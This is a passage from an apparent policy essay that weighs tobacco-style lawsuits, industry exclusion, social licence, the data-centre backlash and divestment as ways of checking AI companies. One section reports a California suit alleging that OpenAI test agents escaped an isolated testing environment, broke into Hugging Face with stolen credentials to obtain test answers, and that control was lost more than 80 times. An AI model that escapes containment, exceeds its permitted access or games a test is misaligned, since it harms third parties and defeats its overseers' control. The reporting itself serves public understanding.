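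Much of the complaint's introduction consists of the executives' own warnings. The nonprofits quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite a filing in which Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write. They also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he added that there would be great companies in the meantime, and a defence lawyer could present the remark as a joke.

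No court had ruled on these claims by mid-November. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. Some of them also face an antitrust suit for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests used agents, software that performs tasks with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

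California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

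Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights the whole community shares. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He had sent the company an investigative subpoena, which lets an attorney general demand evidence before suing. He says OpenAI responded with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

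OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes his statement that the company had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) includes a fuller version, in which he also said that OpenAI had notified the affected organizations.

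California's suit is much less hostile to the industry than the nonprofits' suit. Bonta writes that AI has great potential if companies develop it safely, and he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits it made from them. A settlement could even help OpenAI's reputation, because the company could then say that it tests its models under court-approved rules.

The fines might be small. California can request $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so each would owe about $200,000 if a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation. OpenAI is worth more than $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint. But a judge could impose a far larger sum by counting every misled customer as a separate violation.

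### Causation and future harm

The Hugging Face attack is an easier case than smoking in one respect, because nobody disputes whose agents carried it out. The suits over suicides and shootings are more like Rose Cipollone's, because OpenAI can argue that a person who died was already ill, or that a killer would have acted anyway, and jurors may divide the blame. The states avoided this problem in their tobacco suits by using decades of disease statistics. No comparable evidence exists yet for chatbots.

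Superintelligence poses a different problem, because the injury that campaigners fear most, human extinction, has not happened. Moore could show a judge Mississippi's hospital bills. The nonprofits instead say that AI's dangers have forced them to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted this kind of injury in 2023, in a case that a doctors' association brought against an insurer. It may be enough to get the nonprofits into court, but it is a small loss on which to base an order halting an industry.

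Courts can stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. A judge would close a dynamite store beside a school without waiting for an explosion. But judges usually want strong evidence that the harm is likely, and the dangers of dynamite are well known. Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, and other experts would testify that it is far too high. A judge might also decide, as the Supreme Court did with power companies in 2011, that elected officials should make such a large decision.

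AI plaintiffs can so far prove only modest past harm, and the catastrophic harm is still a forecast. The states that sued tobacco companies had already incurred enormous losses, which is why the companies paid so much to settle. A serious accident could bring AI plaintiffs closer to that position, but many of them are suing to prevent one. A victory for the nonprofits also would not fund a new truth campaign, because private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law.

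### Documents when the danger is already public

AI executives have already said publicly that their products might kill everyone, so an internal memo with the same warning would add little. Their openness may even help them in court if they are accused of hiding the danger.

Documents could still show that companies lied about their precautions, as Bonta alleges. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is the closest equivalent in the AI cases to the tobacco companies' internal memos. It may have an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI publishing the serious incidents and leaving out trivial ones, and discovery should settle whether it does. Discovery could also reveal whether managers overruled staff who wanted to delay a model, whether the company skipped tests it had promised, and whether its lobbyists opposed the laws that its executives praised. The same documents might also show that executives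 took the danger seriously and spent heavily to reduce it, which would weaken the charge of recklessness.

Even damning documents might discredit the AI industry less than the tobacco papers discredited cigarette makers. An AI company that lied about its safeguards can fire the people responsible and build better safeguards. Cigarette makers had no such remedy because they had lied about the product itself. To turn evidence of poor safeguards into a case against building superintelligence at all, campaigners would have to show that no developer could make it safe.

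The public may also see less, because judges can seal trade secrets and would have good reason to seal instructions for a cyberattack or the results of a bioweapons test. Campaigners who want an AI archive like Minnesota's would have to make publication a condition of any settlement, with exceptions for material too dangerous to release.

Lawsuits can also discourage the honesty they rely on for evidence. In 1985 a Brown & Williamson lawyer proposed labelling some of the company's scientific papers "deadwood" and shipping them abroad, out of reach of American courts. If AI executives see their warnings quoted against them, their lawyers will advise them to stop giving warnings, and perhaps to stop recording the tests that prompted them. A law requiring companies to report incidents would reduce this danger by making it an offence not to report them.

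## Keeping an industry out of policymaking

The tobacco companies' internal papers also showed that they wanted voluntary agreements with governments because these held off binding laws and gave executives access to officials. British ministers relied on such agreements from 1972, and the first put "health hints" such as "leave a long stub" on cigarette packets. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, cite a 1989 planning document as proof that the companies knew such agreements did not work. Revelations like this helped persuade most of the world's governments to promise, by treaty, to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry. This promise limits the industry's say in health policy without taking away its right to operate.

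### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in February 2005. It had 183 parties by March 2026 (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026), but the United States has never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, point out that no other treaty negotiated through the WHO aims to manage the risks posed by a named industry.

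In November 2008 the parties adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which start from "a fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. The main recommendations follow from that principle:

- Officials should deal with tobacco companies only when they strictly need to in order to regulate them, and in public whenever possible.
- Governments should refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and any bill that the industry drafted or helped to draft.
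- Nobody who works for the industry should sit on a body that sets health policy, or on a national delegation to the treaty's conferences.
- Companies should regularly report their production, revenue, lobbying, philanthropy and political donations, and pay penalties if they lie.
- Governments should take no part in the companies' "socially responsible" projects, accept no money from them, and stop the companies from publicizing them.

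The ban on responsibility schemes covers even donations that do some good, such as money for a school's books, because these gifts improve a tobacco company's image and introduce its executives to politicians. Gilmore and colleagues report that the real purpose of the industry's programmes to prevent youth smoking, often run jointly with governments, was to fight regulation.

### Compliance and effect

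Article 5.3 is binding, but its guidelines are only recommendations, and most governments have ignored most of them. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared the laws and practices of 155 countries in January 2015 with 24 of the recommendations, and found that they had acted on 16% of them. The figure may be too low, because many governments described their rules poorly and few answered the researchers' emails. But the researchers also gave full credit for measures that only partly matched a recommendation, which would raise the figure.

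Many of the rules apply only to health ministries, so companies can lobby other departments. *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) draws on 115 interviews in Ethiopia, Uganda and India. Health officials generally knew about Article 5.3 and supported it, while trade and finance officials often knew little about it. A Ugandan trade official accepted that there was a conflict of interest but said "you have to support the economy".

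Indian states have adopted their own versions of the policy of keeping the tobacco industry out of policymaking. For *Implementing the World Health Organization*, Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 258 officials and campaigners in 17 states. Fewer than half of the 17 had an active committee to oversee the policy, but participants thought that visible interference had declined and that the policy helped some agencies turn down industry money. Hidden interference may have continued, since tobacco companies increasingly work through front groups.

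Countries' protections against industry interference can also weaken. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), a civil society review of 100 countries, reports that scores worsened in 46 and improved in 34. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd in two years. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* attributes this largely to the repeal of its smoke-free generation laws, tax cuts that benefited Philip Morris, and people moving between politics and lobbying.

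*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries using an earlier edition of the index. A score ten points worse on the 100-point index was associated with an adult daily smoking rate about 1.7 percentage points higher and with slightly weaker tobacco control. The link with smoking held for men but not for women.

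This is weak evidence that shutting the industry out reduces smoking. A government determined to cut smoking would probably both avoid tobacco companies and pass strict laws, even if avoiding them made no difference. The index also counts favours to the industry, such as tax breaks, so a country with weak tobacco policies may score badly for that reason alone. The best support for Article 5.3 is still the industry's own account of what it gained from access.

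### Fossil fuel lobbyists at the climate talks

Tobacco companies are barred from the tobacco treaty's conferences but still try to influence them from outside. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, partly blamed the companies for the lack of agreement on e-cigarettes and plastic filters at the November 2025 meeting. Oil companies, by contrast, attend the annual UN climate conference, known as COP, in large numbers.

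Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 organizations, wants the UN to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy for the climate talks. Each year it searches the list of participants for lobbyists. It found at least 2,456 from the fossil fuel industry at the 2023 conference in Dubai (Global Witness, *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks*) and 1,773 the next year in Baku (Global Witness, *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*). The Wire reports 1,602 for the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil. The falling numbers don't show that the campaign is winning, because fossil fuel lobbyists made up one in 25 participants in Belém, their largest share yet, according to the coalition's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025).

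For the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, the Kick Big Polluters Out coalition counted organizations with a record of obstructing climate policy, so its total isn't comparable with those from earlier years. Its *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 of these organizations, including 60 from the fossil fuel industry. ExxonMobil sent 13 people.

The campaign has won less than its tobacco counterpart mainly because many governments want the lobbyists at climate talks. Of the delegates the coalition identified in Antalya, 222 had badges that governments give to guests, and 31 were on countries' official negotiating teams. The president of the Dubai conference, Sultan Al Jaber, also ran Abu Dhabi's national oil company. The climate treaty has no equivalent of Article 5.3, and a few oil producers could block one because countries take decisions by consensus.

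Deciding whom to exclude is also harder in climate policy than in tobacco policy. A cigarette maker's interest in tobacco policy is obvious, but the largest delegation on the coalition's 2026 list came from the International Emissions Trading Association, which promotes carbon markets. Some governments see those markets as part of the solution to climate change. The list also includes banks and Amazon.

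Campaigners have had some success with individual governments. *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) reports that European Union governments brought fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 in Antalya than before. But Italy increased its total from 12 to 50, according to *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026).

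### Studies of AI companies' influence

Researchers have begun to study whether AI companies are achieving regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasized certain goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials consider), 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often each kind of influence occurs.

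In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. They collected 25 of the articles themselves and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common argument against regulation, which appeared in 16 articles, was that it stifles innovation.

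Two researchers labeled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Other readers might well have settled these differences differently. The choice of articles also had a large effect, as lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team had collected and in 3% of those from Reuters.

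Some of the mechanisms are also much broader than capture. A company can break copyright law, for example, without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any law. The study is therefore more useful as a list of things to watch for than as proof that AI companies control their regulators.

Birhane and colleagues use the example of tobacco to argue that governments need binding rules for their dealings with industry, a clear separation of public and private interests, and protection for academic research. They draw on the climate movement to argue for the value of public pressure, citing strong evidence that activism can shift public opinion and moderate evidence that it can influence voting. They also admit that campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries have often failed to curb corporate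 power.

### AI companies inside the process

Events in the autumn of 2026 show how far AI policy is from the tobacco model. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that evaluate models would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

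Under the tobacco guidelines, officials should refuse such a draft however good it is. Anthropic's defenders could say that all kinds of interest groups write bills for Congress, and that a modest bill may be the only one that can pass. But the draft shows why campaigners distrust the practice, since Anthropic had publicly asked for regulation and was privately proposing a milder version than others wanted.

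On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call closely resembles the voluntary agreements that British ministers used to make with cigarette companies. It may still be better than nothing, because neither the United States nor China signed, and a binding treaty without them would not cover the leading developers.

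The third case concerns outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

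Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't choose who comes or limit what they see, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR does have one advantage, which is that it can publish its findings, while bank examiners usually have to keep theirs secret. Its October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report agreed that the risk from the company's models was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still criticize it, though the arrangement will face a harder test when a bad report would delay a valuable product.

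### The argument for exclusion

The case for treating AI companies as the treaty treats tobacco companies has four premises:

1. AI companies have to make money for their investors.
2. Good policy on frontier AI would reduce their profits.
3. Companies that help make policy will weaken it to protect their profits, and officials can't reliably prevent this.
4. Governments can get what they need from the companies without letting them help make policy.

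If all four are true, governments should keep AI companies out of policymaking.

Tobacco companies lose from almost any successful health measure, because every smoker who quits is a lost customer. AI companies also need to make money, even though some have public-spirited aims as well, but whether good policy would reduce their profits depends on the policy. An AI company may gain from a rule that stops its models from helping terrorists, because customers and investors also want to avoid a disaster, but it would lose a great deal from a ban on superintelligence. The phrase "irreconcilable conflict" therefore describes the dispute over superintelligence much better than it describes most AI regulation.

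Gilmore and colleagues would reject this distinction. They argue that the conflict arises from companies' duty to maximize profit, whatever they sell, so no industry should help develop a policy that could affect its sales. That rule would justify excluding AI companies, but it would also stop lift manufacturers from helping to write safety standards for lifts. A rule that covers every industry would also do less to delegitimize any one of them. The WHO's guidelines, by contrast, single out tobacco because its products are lethal.

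The tobacco papers and Anthropic's draft support the claim that companies will weaken policy. However, safety advocates spotted the draft's weaknesses as soon as they could read it. This suggests that secrecy is a large part of the problem, and that publishing companies' proposals and meeting records would solve some of it.

### What governments need from the companies

The hardest objection to keeping AI companies out of policymaking is that governments can't regulate frontier AI without their help. Health researchers could buy cigarettes in any shop, count deaths from public records, and work out without Philip Morris's help that a higher tax would reduce smoking. But outsiders can't buy an AI model that its developer hasn't released, and often only the developer knows how it behaved in testing. Many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies. Officials who never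 spoke to them might write rules that are easy to evade or that forbid harmless work.

Part of this objection is exaggerated. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to US federal agencies about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Officials would therefore lose little published evidence if they gave companies' comments less weight. But the study counted citations, and the information governments most need from AI companies is unpublished.

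Governments can demand that information without letting companies help decide what to do with it. The tobacco guidelines already keep companies out of policymaking while requiring them to report information. An AI law could likewise require developers to hand over test results and incident reports and give officials access to unreleased models, with penalties for false answers. Officials and independent experts would then write the rules.

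Compulsory disclosure works only if officials know what to ask for and can check the answers. According to the attorney general, California's subpoena to OpenAI produced very little. A government would need its own staff who could run tests and recognize evasive replies, and Wei and colleagues recommend building this expertise. Hiring such staff would be expensive because AI companies pay far more than governments do, but a levy on the companies could cover the cost. Governments could also choose the evaluators who work inside AI companies and set the terms of their access, which would make these evaluators much more like bank examiners.

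Other arrangements give companies a limited voice. Gilmore and colleagues rank Britain among the countries that apply Article 5.3 most fully, yet Britain still lets tobacco companies respond to public consultations, according to the University of Bath's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025). Gilmore and colleagues also accept that once officials have chosen a policy, they may need to consult an industry about how to carry it out. A legislature could exclude AI companies from the decision about whether anyone may build superintelligence, since that mostly depends on how much risk the public will accept. It could then consult the companies' engineers, on the record, about how to detect developers that break the rule.

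These arrangements would restrict only formal influence. A company barred from meetings can still fund election campaigns or hire former officials, and tobacco companies have responded to exclusion by working through other groups. Governments must also want to exclude the industry. The tobacco treaty came after the companies' internal documents had disgraced them, whereas governments willingly signed the Paris Call alongside AI companies.

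## Social licence to operate and how it is lost

A government that wants to distance itself from an industry needs voters who no longer accept that industry. Mining companies use the term "social licence to operate" for the informal, continuing acceptance of a business by the people it affects. Most writers credit the phrase to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, in the late 1990s, although *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (2026) challenges this history. In 1996, a mine in the Philippines that Placer Dome partly owned spilled waste into the Boac River. Mining companies are unusually vulnerable to local opposition because they can't move the ore deposits they mine.

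In 2011 Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, who advised mining companies, described four levels of social licence:

- **Withheld or withdrawn:** People oppose the project and may try to stop it.
- **Acceptance:** They think the company has a legitimate claim to be there, and tolerate it.
- **Approval:** They also find the company credible, and are glad to have the project.
- **Identification:** They trust the company so fully that they regard the project as partly their own and defend it against critics.

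A social licence differs from legal permission, which an official grants in writing and a court can enforce. A mine with every permit may still face a blockade. A social licence also differs from reputation, which is what the public thinks of a company. An oil company with a bad national reputation may be welcome in a town where it employs half the adults. People who like Google's search engine may not want one of its data centres near their homes.

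### Criticisms of the idea

The word "licence" is misleading because nobody issues a social licence. Yates and Horvath (2013) call it informal and intangible, and note that a company may struggle to tell whether it has one. Groups in the same place can also disagree about whether to accept a company. *Social licence power imbalances and levels of consciousness* examines a 2004 agreement between a diamond company and an Inuit organization in Cambridge Bay, in northern Canada, and concludes that acceptance was uneven and reflected unequal power over decisions. Proctor (2021), in *A theoretical model for social licence to operate for the mining sector*, tested the core premises of existing models against mining in south-eastern Europe and found them inadequate.

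Companies can also use the phrase to claim public consent without holding a vote. The consultancy Arthur D. Little concedes that a social licence is "neither formally granted nor reliably measured", but recommends the concept for understanding what people think and how to influence them. A company that follows this advice may treat opposition as a risk to manage, without asking whether its neighbours are right to refuse. Still, it is much easier to see that a company has lost its licence than that it has one, because opponents block roads, vote out councillors and persuade officials to refuse permits.

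### How fracking lost its licence in England

The energy company Cuadrilla lost local acceptance in Lancashire over about eight years. It wanted to frack for gas, which means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Its first attempt, near Blackpool in 2011, caused two small earthquakes. The government halted the work, then let it resume provided that companies paused whenever they caused a tremor above magnitude 0.5. In 2013 the advertising regulator ruled that a Cuadrilla leaflet had exaggerated the safety of its methods.

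Residents formed groups, national environmental organizations joined them, and protesters blocked lorries. In June 2015 county councillors refused permission for a new site at Preston New Road, although their planning officers had recommended approval. Ministers overruled the councillors the next year. When fracking began there in 2018, tremors repeatedly exceeded the magnitude 0.5 limit, and Cuadrilla asked the government to relax it. Residents who had heard that the limit would protect them could reasonably see the request as a broken promise.

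In August 2019 fracking caused a magnitude 2.9 tremor that shook houses. That November, weeks before a general election, the Conservative government, which had championed fracking, suspended it throughout England. Liz Truss lifted the suspension as prime minister in 2022 and promised to require local consent, but by then approving fracking was politically riskier than refusing it. Many of her own MPs objected, and her successor restored the suspension within weeks.

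The council's refusal did not stop Cuadrilla while ministers still supported the company. Ministers could also abandon fracking without losing many jobs or any commercial gas production.

### The data centre backlash

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, became unpopular much faster. In August 2025, 43% of Americans favoured having one near their home and 42% opposed it. Heatmap's *75% of Americans Now Oppose Local Data Center Development* (2026), which used the same question throughout, put opposition at 75% a year later. That figure comes from a poll of 2,045 registered voters reached by text message, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

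Data centres seem to be unusually unpopular, even compared with other large buildings, which people often object to having near their homes. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026) describes a poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in which 46% opposed data centres and 26% supported them. Every other type of project in the poll, including roads, housing and wind farms, had more supporters than opponents.

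Opponents of data centres most often mention water, energy use and electricity prices, according to a Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2026). *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) also lists noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure. Others fear that AI will take their jobs. People in Lancashire felt the ground shake, but only 8% of Americans say they know that they live near a data centre, so most opponents there must be objecting to harm they expect or have heard about.

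New York went furthest of any state. On 4 June 2026 its legislature passed a one-year pause on certain permits for large data centres, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own order for a pause of up to a year. It stops state agencies from approving discretionary permits for data centres that draw at least 50 megawatts, but projects that already have all their permits can go ahead (Quartz, 2026). Hochul gave utility bills and natural resources as her reasons (King, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). The pause had little effect on the industry at first because New York had almost no data centres (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, 2026).

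*Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 500 American towns and counties had blocked or restricted data centres by August. Other counts are far lower. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a pause or ban, though Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) says the true number is probably higher. A July report by the Bipartisan Policy Center identified 54 local moratoriums, according to S&P Global. The figure of 500 includes milder restrictions, which probably explains part of the gap. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by early August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Pauses are temporary, so even the figure of 500 does not show that 500 places have rejected data centres permanently.

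Voters have made it risky for officials to approve data centres. In Independence, Missouri, the city council approved one by five votes to four. Two of the five supporters lost their primaries, and in September 68% of voters chose to recall a third. Greenwood reports that Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centres by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter control. A Politico analysis cited in Heatmap's *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers* (2026) found that none of the more than 100 campaign advertisements that mentioned data centres presented them favourably.

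Opposition to data centres has spread across both parties. In Heatmap's August poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. Republican governors in Texas and Nebraska have ordered audits or limited tax breaks. But President Trump has attacked communities that block data centres (TechRadar, 2026), and *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) describes attitudes as increasingly polarized. If Republicans come to see opposition as a Democratic cause, the backlash could narrow.

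### Polls on AI and its makers

Americans are suspicious of AI companies' motives but also see benefits in their work. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI's use to" do each of four things. Most said the companies were encouraging its use to give themselves more power (78%) and to replace human workers (78%), but most also said they were doing so to make scientific and medical advances (71%) and to make tasks easier (68%).

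Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% chose "too fast" over "about right" or "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose it (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same overall figure, 63%, for a February survey that also let people say they were not sure.

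CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans in a September poll wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. In the NORC survey, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half said the same of promoting innovation.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the best-known poll on prohibiting superintelligence, a survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Because that figure includes people who would allow superintelligence under those conditions, it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban. Respondents also didn't have to weigh a prohibition against losing medical advances or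 falling behind China.

### Buildings and the research inside them

A town may reject a data centre without rejecting AI. Many residents' complaints are about how the building operates, and a developer could address them by paying for its own power supply, using less water or making less noise. In a July poll of 2,202 registered voters published by the campaign group ARI (2026), 58% said they would let a project go ahead if it had to disclose its electricity use, pay for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. Another 24% would stop it and 18% were not sure.

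The question probably raised support, because it listed safeguards and left out water, noise and jobs. Even so, the answers suggest that many people would give data centres a conditional licence. Consistent with this, Jackson and Bernard advise local officials in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (2026) to use a pause to set terms for developers. No such terms, including those on noise or efficiency, would satisfy someone who thinks that nobody should build superintelligence.

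Local refusal also has limited power over research. A mining company has to dig where the ore is, but an AI company can train a model in one state and employ its researchers in another. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, reports that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are going elsewhere. A local official who can refuse a building permit usually has no say over what a company trains in an existing data centre. If enough places refused, companies would have less computing power and would probably train large models more slowly, but they would not need anyone's permission to continue.

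Some evidence suggests that people object to more than the buildings. In late August, 51% of Americans said new data centres were bad for the country and 20% said they were good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). Someone who cared only about noise would have little reason to mind a data centre in another state. In *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors*, Ellmen (2026) attributes part of the resistance to deep suspicion of the AI industry, which has also made some investors uneasy.

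General concern about AI has hardly changed while opposition to data centres has soared. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Other measures have worsened. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

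Two explanations fit these figures. Rising electricity bills and news coverage may have turned people against data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI. Or people may have been worried about AI for years and finally found something nearby to vote against. If the second is right, campaigners against superintelligence have many potential supporters in these towns, but they would still have to persuade people whose immediate goal is to stop a data centre.

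### Using AI while disapproving of it

AI companies can answer hostile polls by pointing to growing use of their products. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of American adults who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. If people use a company's product more and more, it seems odd to say they have withheld its social licence.

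The use of today's chatbots shows that many people accept them, at least in Thomson and Boutilier's sense of tolerating them. It is weaker evidence of approval, since some people use AI only because their employer expects it or their competitors use it. It also leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI but would still bear the risks. And a customer who pays for help with spreadsheets has not agreed to an attempt to build superintelligence. Similarly, British households kept heating their homes with gas while fracking became too unpopular to defend. They could consistently want gas without wanting Cuadrilla to drill for it in Lancashire.

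AI users could similarly distinguish chatbots from superintelligence, and the polls in favour of slowing down suggest that many already do. Politicians would find that distinction easier to defend than a general attack on AI. England suspended fracking without cutting off anyone's heating, and a ban on training more powerful models could likewise leave existing chatbots running. A long halt to data centres might make those chatbots slower or more expensive, which would give users a reason to side with the companies.

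## Divestment and its effect on the cost of capital

People may own part of an AI company through a pension fund or a university endowment. Divestment by such investors could hurt an industry directly by leaving fewer willing buyers for its shares and bonds. Companies would then have to offer a higher return to raise money, and could afford fewer projects. Divestment could also hurt the industry indirectly if a respected university or church disgraces the companies by publicly refusing to profit from them, which would make laws against them more likely. The direct effect on large companies seems to be very small. The indirect effect may be larger but is much harder to measure.

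### The size of the movement

Campaigners used divestment against tobacco companies and apartheid South Africa long before they used it against oil companies. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) describes three waves of divestment. Religious groups and organizations close to the issue sell first, then universities and cities, and finally large pension funds and investors around the world. The American Cancer Society and other health bodies sold their tobacco shares in the 1980s, and Harvard announced in 1990 that it had sold nearly $58 million worth. But after three decades, only about 80 organizations and funds had sold a substantial part of their tobacco shares, out of more than 1,000 that might have.

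The fossil fuel divestment movement grew much faster, from 181 institutions in 2014 to 1,591 in 2023, according to *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023). Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* now lists 1,731 institutions with a combined value of about $40.76 trillion.

That sum is the institutions' total assets, which are far larger than the amount they have sold. A pension fund with $100 billion, of which $3 billion is in fossil fuels, adds the full $100 billion to the total. Ansar and colleagues estimated that public pension funds had 2% to 5% of their assets in fossil fuel shares, and American universities 2% to 3%. If every institution on the list had 2% to 5% in these shares and sold them all, the sales would total about $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Many promised to sell less than that. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements*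 classifies 116 announcements from 2014 to 2019, 49 as full divestment, 40 as covering only coal and 27 as partial. The database also includes campaign groups such as 350.org itself.

### How refusing shares could raise a company's costs

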